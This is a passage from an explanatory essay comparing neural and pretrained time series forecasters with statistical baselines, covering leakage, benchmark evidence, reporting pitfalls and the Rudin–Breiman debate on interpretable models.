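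In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, the statistician Rob Hyndman (2026) says that time series foundation models have really changed how people produce forecasts, but have not yet been shown to be more accurate in general. One problem is that many comparisons use poorly implemented statistical baselines. Another is leakage, where a model was trained on the test data. Hyndman cites a 2025 study of 401 datasets used across 22 pretrained forecasters, which found that only 6% of the datasets were absent from every model's training data. Even unseen series can leak information if they share a shock, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, with series in the training data.

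The gap also depends on how well the statistical model is prepared. Montero-Manso and Scharth cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which ARIMA with a mature preprocessing pipeline matched or beat pretrained forecasters on the Monash archive, a public collection of time series. Hyndman recommends that organisations test models on their own data by refitting and forecasting from many successive dates, and that they compare running costs as well as errors.

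Scoring models on data from after their training also reduces leakage. The *Future-only ranking* of June 2026 lists 47 public models, and pretrained networks hold the top nine places. Two versions of Toto lead, Chronos-2 is fifth and TimesFM 2.5 is seventh. TiRex is third, which shows that a recurrent design can still compete with Transformers. The ranking is better evidence for the order among pretrained models than for the size of their lead over ARIMA.

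### What differs between the tasks

**Related series.** How much the series have in common matters more than how many there are. M4 had more than twice as many series as M5, but they came from unrelated sources, and pure machine learning did badly. Moretti and colleagues' linear regressions show the same effect without a neural network. The weather data contain 21 different quantities, such as temperature and pressure, and fitting a separate regression to each lowered the squared error by 17% compared with a shared one. The traffic data come from 862 similar road sensors, and the shared regression was 4% better. A network that shares its weights across hundreds of rivers or thousands of products benefits in the same way as the shared traffic regression.

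**Length of history.** A short history is a serious problem for a network that has to learn from it alone, as the 2018 comparison shows. But a network already trained on other series can have an advantage over classical models when the history is short, because classical estimates are then least reliable. In Montero-Manso and Scharth's simulations, a network recognised trends and seasonal cycles better than the standard statistical criterion did. Both methods improved with more data, and the network's lead shrank.

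**Covariates.** Smyl observes that machine learning has done well in fields such as energy, where series are often numerous, long and accompanied by explanatory variables. Covariates also help simple models. In Moretti and colleagues' tests, calendar information cut DLinear's error on solar power from 0.285 to 0.246, and PatchTST's on traffic from 0.383 to 0.355. Giving only the network calendar information therefore exaggerates the network's value in a comparison. A deep model is more useful when the effects of covariates depend on one another, for example if a price cut raises sales only on weekdays, because a linear model includes such combinations only if someone specifies them.

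When the next change is almost unpredictable, a flexible model has almost no pattern to fit, so its flexibility tends to add error. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They trained 12 LSTM designs and 12 simpler recurrent designs 30 times each, 720 networks in all, on data from 2006 to 2021. They then tested the networks on 966 trading days up to July 2025.

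Forecasting no change gave a typical error (RMSE) of 53.16 index points. In the local level model, this forecast is a Kalman filter with no observation noise and a gain of 1. No network design had a lower average error. The best network, a three-layer recurrent design, had an error of 53.97, compared with 54.06 for the best LSTM and 54.63 for the best linear regression. Averaging the forecasts of ten networks lowered the error to 53.71 for the recurrent design and 53.90 for the LSTM. Neither result differed significantly from the no-change forecast (p = 0.25 and 0.18).

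Sitaula and Opitz also explain how the same kind of network can appear to succeed. Smoothing the test prices before scoring can lower the measured error by 10 to 20 points without improving the forecast of the real price. Reporting only the best of many training runs can lower it by another 1 to 3 points. One of their 180 single-layer simple recurrent networks did beat the no-change forecast, with an error of 52.99. They estimate that smoothing and selective reporting together could turn a true error of about 55 points into a reported 34. Readers could not notice either problem without the no-change forecast in the comparison.

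The test put the networks at a slight disadvantage because they had to predict the index level, which rose well above its range in the training data. Part of their task was therefore to learn to copy the last price. A network that predicted the change could match the benchmark by always predicting zero. This would probably remove the networks' small deficit, but there is no sign that it would put them ahead. Sitaula and Opitz suggest predicting returns or volatility instead. Volatility is the more promising target because calm and turbulent days tend to cluster.

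**Horizon.** In the 2018 comparison, Makridakis and colleagues also forecast up to 18 months ahead with the two best networks. The Bayesian network's percentage error was 5% higher than the Theta method's over the first six months and 12% higher over the last six. The gap in scaled error was smaller. Both methods scored 0.64 over the first six months, and the network scored 1.20 against Theta's 1.17 over the last six. Averaged over all horizons, the network's scaled error was slightly lower than that of two of the exponential smoothing methods. This contradicts the paper's summary, which says that statistical methods had lower errors on both measures at every horizon.

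Some of the loss at long horizons came from feeding forecasts back in as inputs. Producing all 18 forecasts at once avoids this, but it raised the perceptron's average percentage error from 12.3% to 13.5%. The network then had to learn 18 outputs from one short series. Smyl's hybrid and most pretrained forecasters can also produce many steps at once successfully because they learn from many series. With enough related data, long horizons are therefore less of a problem for networks than they seemed in 2018.

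### Rudin's argument and the reply

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people wrongly assume they must give up accuracy to get a model they can read. When structured data has meaningful variables and is carefully prepared, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. For example, a rule list using age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in American courts.

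Part of the argument is about explanations. A surrogate model that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and a surrogate that always agreed could simply replace it. The other part explains why a readable alternative should exist. Take all the models whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

$$\{\, f : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

If the data are limited or noisy, many different models fall within this margin. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to contain a readable one. Rudin presents this as a reason to expect and look for such a model, but doesn't claim that every problem has one.

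Much of the forecasting evidence is consistent with this. On the stock index, the set includes the simplest forecast. The storage model that matched the LSTM on rivers also fits Rudin's account, because its developer found it by repeatedly looking for what earlier versions had missed.

One reply is that a readable model, even if it probably exists, still has to be found, and Rudin acknowledges that building one can take a lot of computation and expertise. Hydrologists had used LSTMs for years before a storage model of similar accuracy appeared. A forecaster who needs results next month has to compare the network with the readable models available now.

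A stronger reply comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who described the same abundance of good models in 2001 but drew a different lesson from it. If many models predict equally well but give different accounts of the data, the fact that one is easy to read is no evidence that its account is true. The accounts can differ widely, as in the milk shop. With Q = 1 and R = 2, the best gain is 0.5 and the forecast variance is 4. Gains of 0.4 and 0.6 raise that variance by less than 2%, so it would be hard to tell the three apart from a short sales record. Yet a gain of 0.4 implies that Q is 0.27 times R, so a shopkeeper using it would conclude that most of the daily variation is chance. A gain of 0.6 implies that Q is 0.9 times R, which would suggest that demand itself changes nearly as much as the noise.

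Rudin's argument is strongest when people need to check how a model reaches its forecast, because they can check a readable model even if other models fit the data equally well. Breiman's objection applies when people want to learn about the world from the model's parameters. In that case, the shopkeeper can report the whole range of Q/R values that fit the sales, which is much harder to do with an LSTM's weights than with two parameters.
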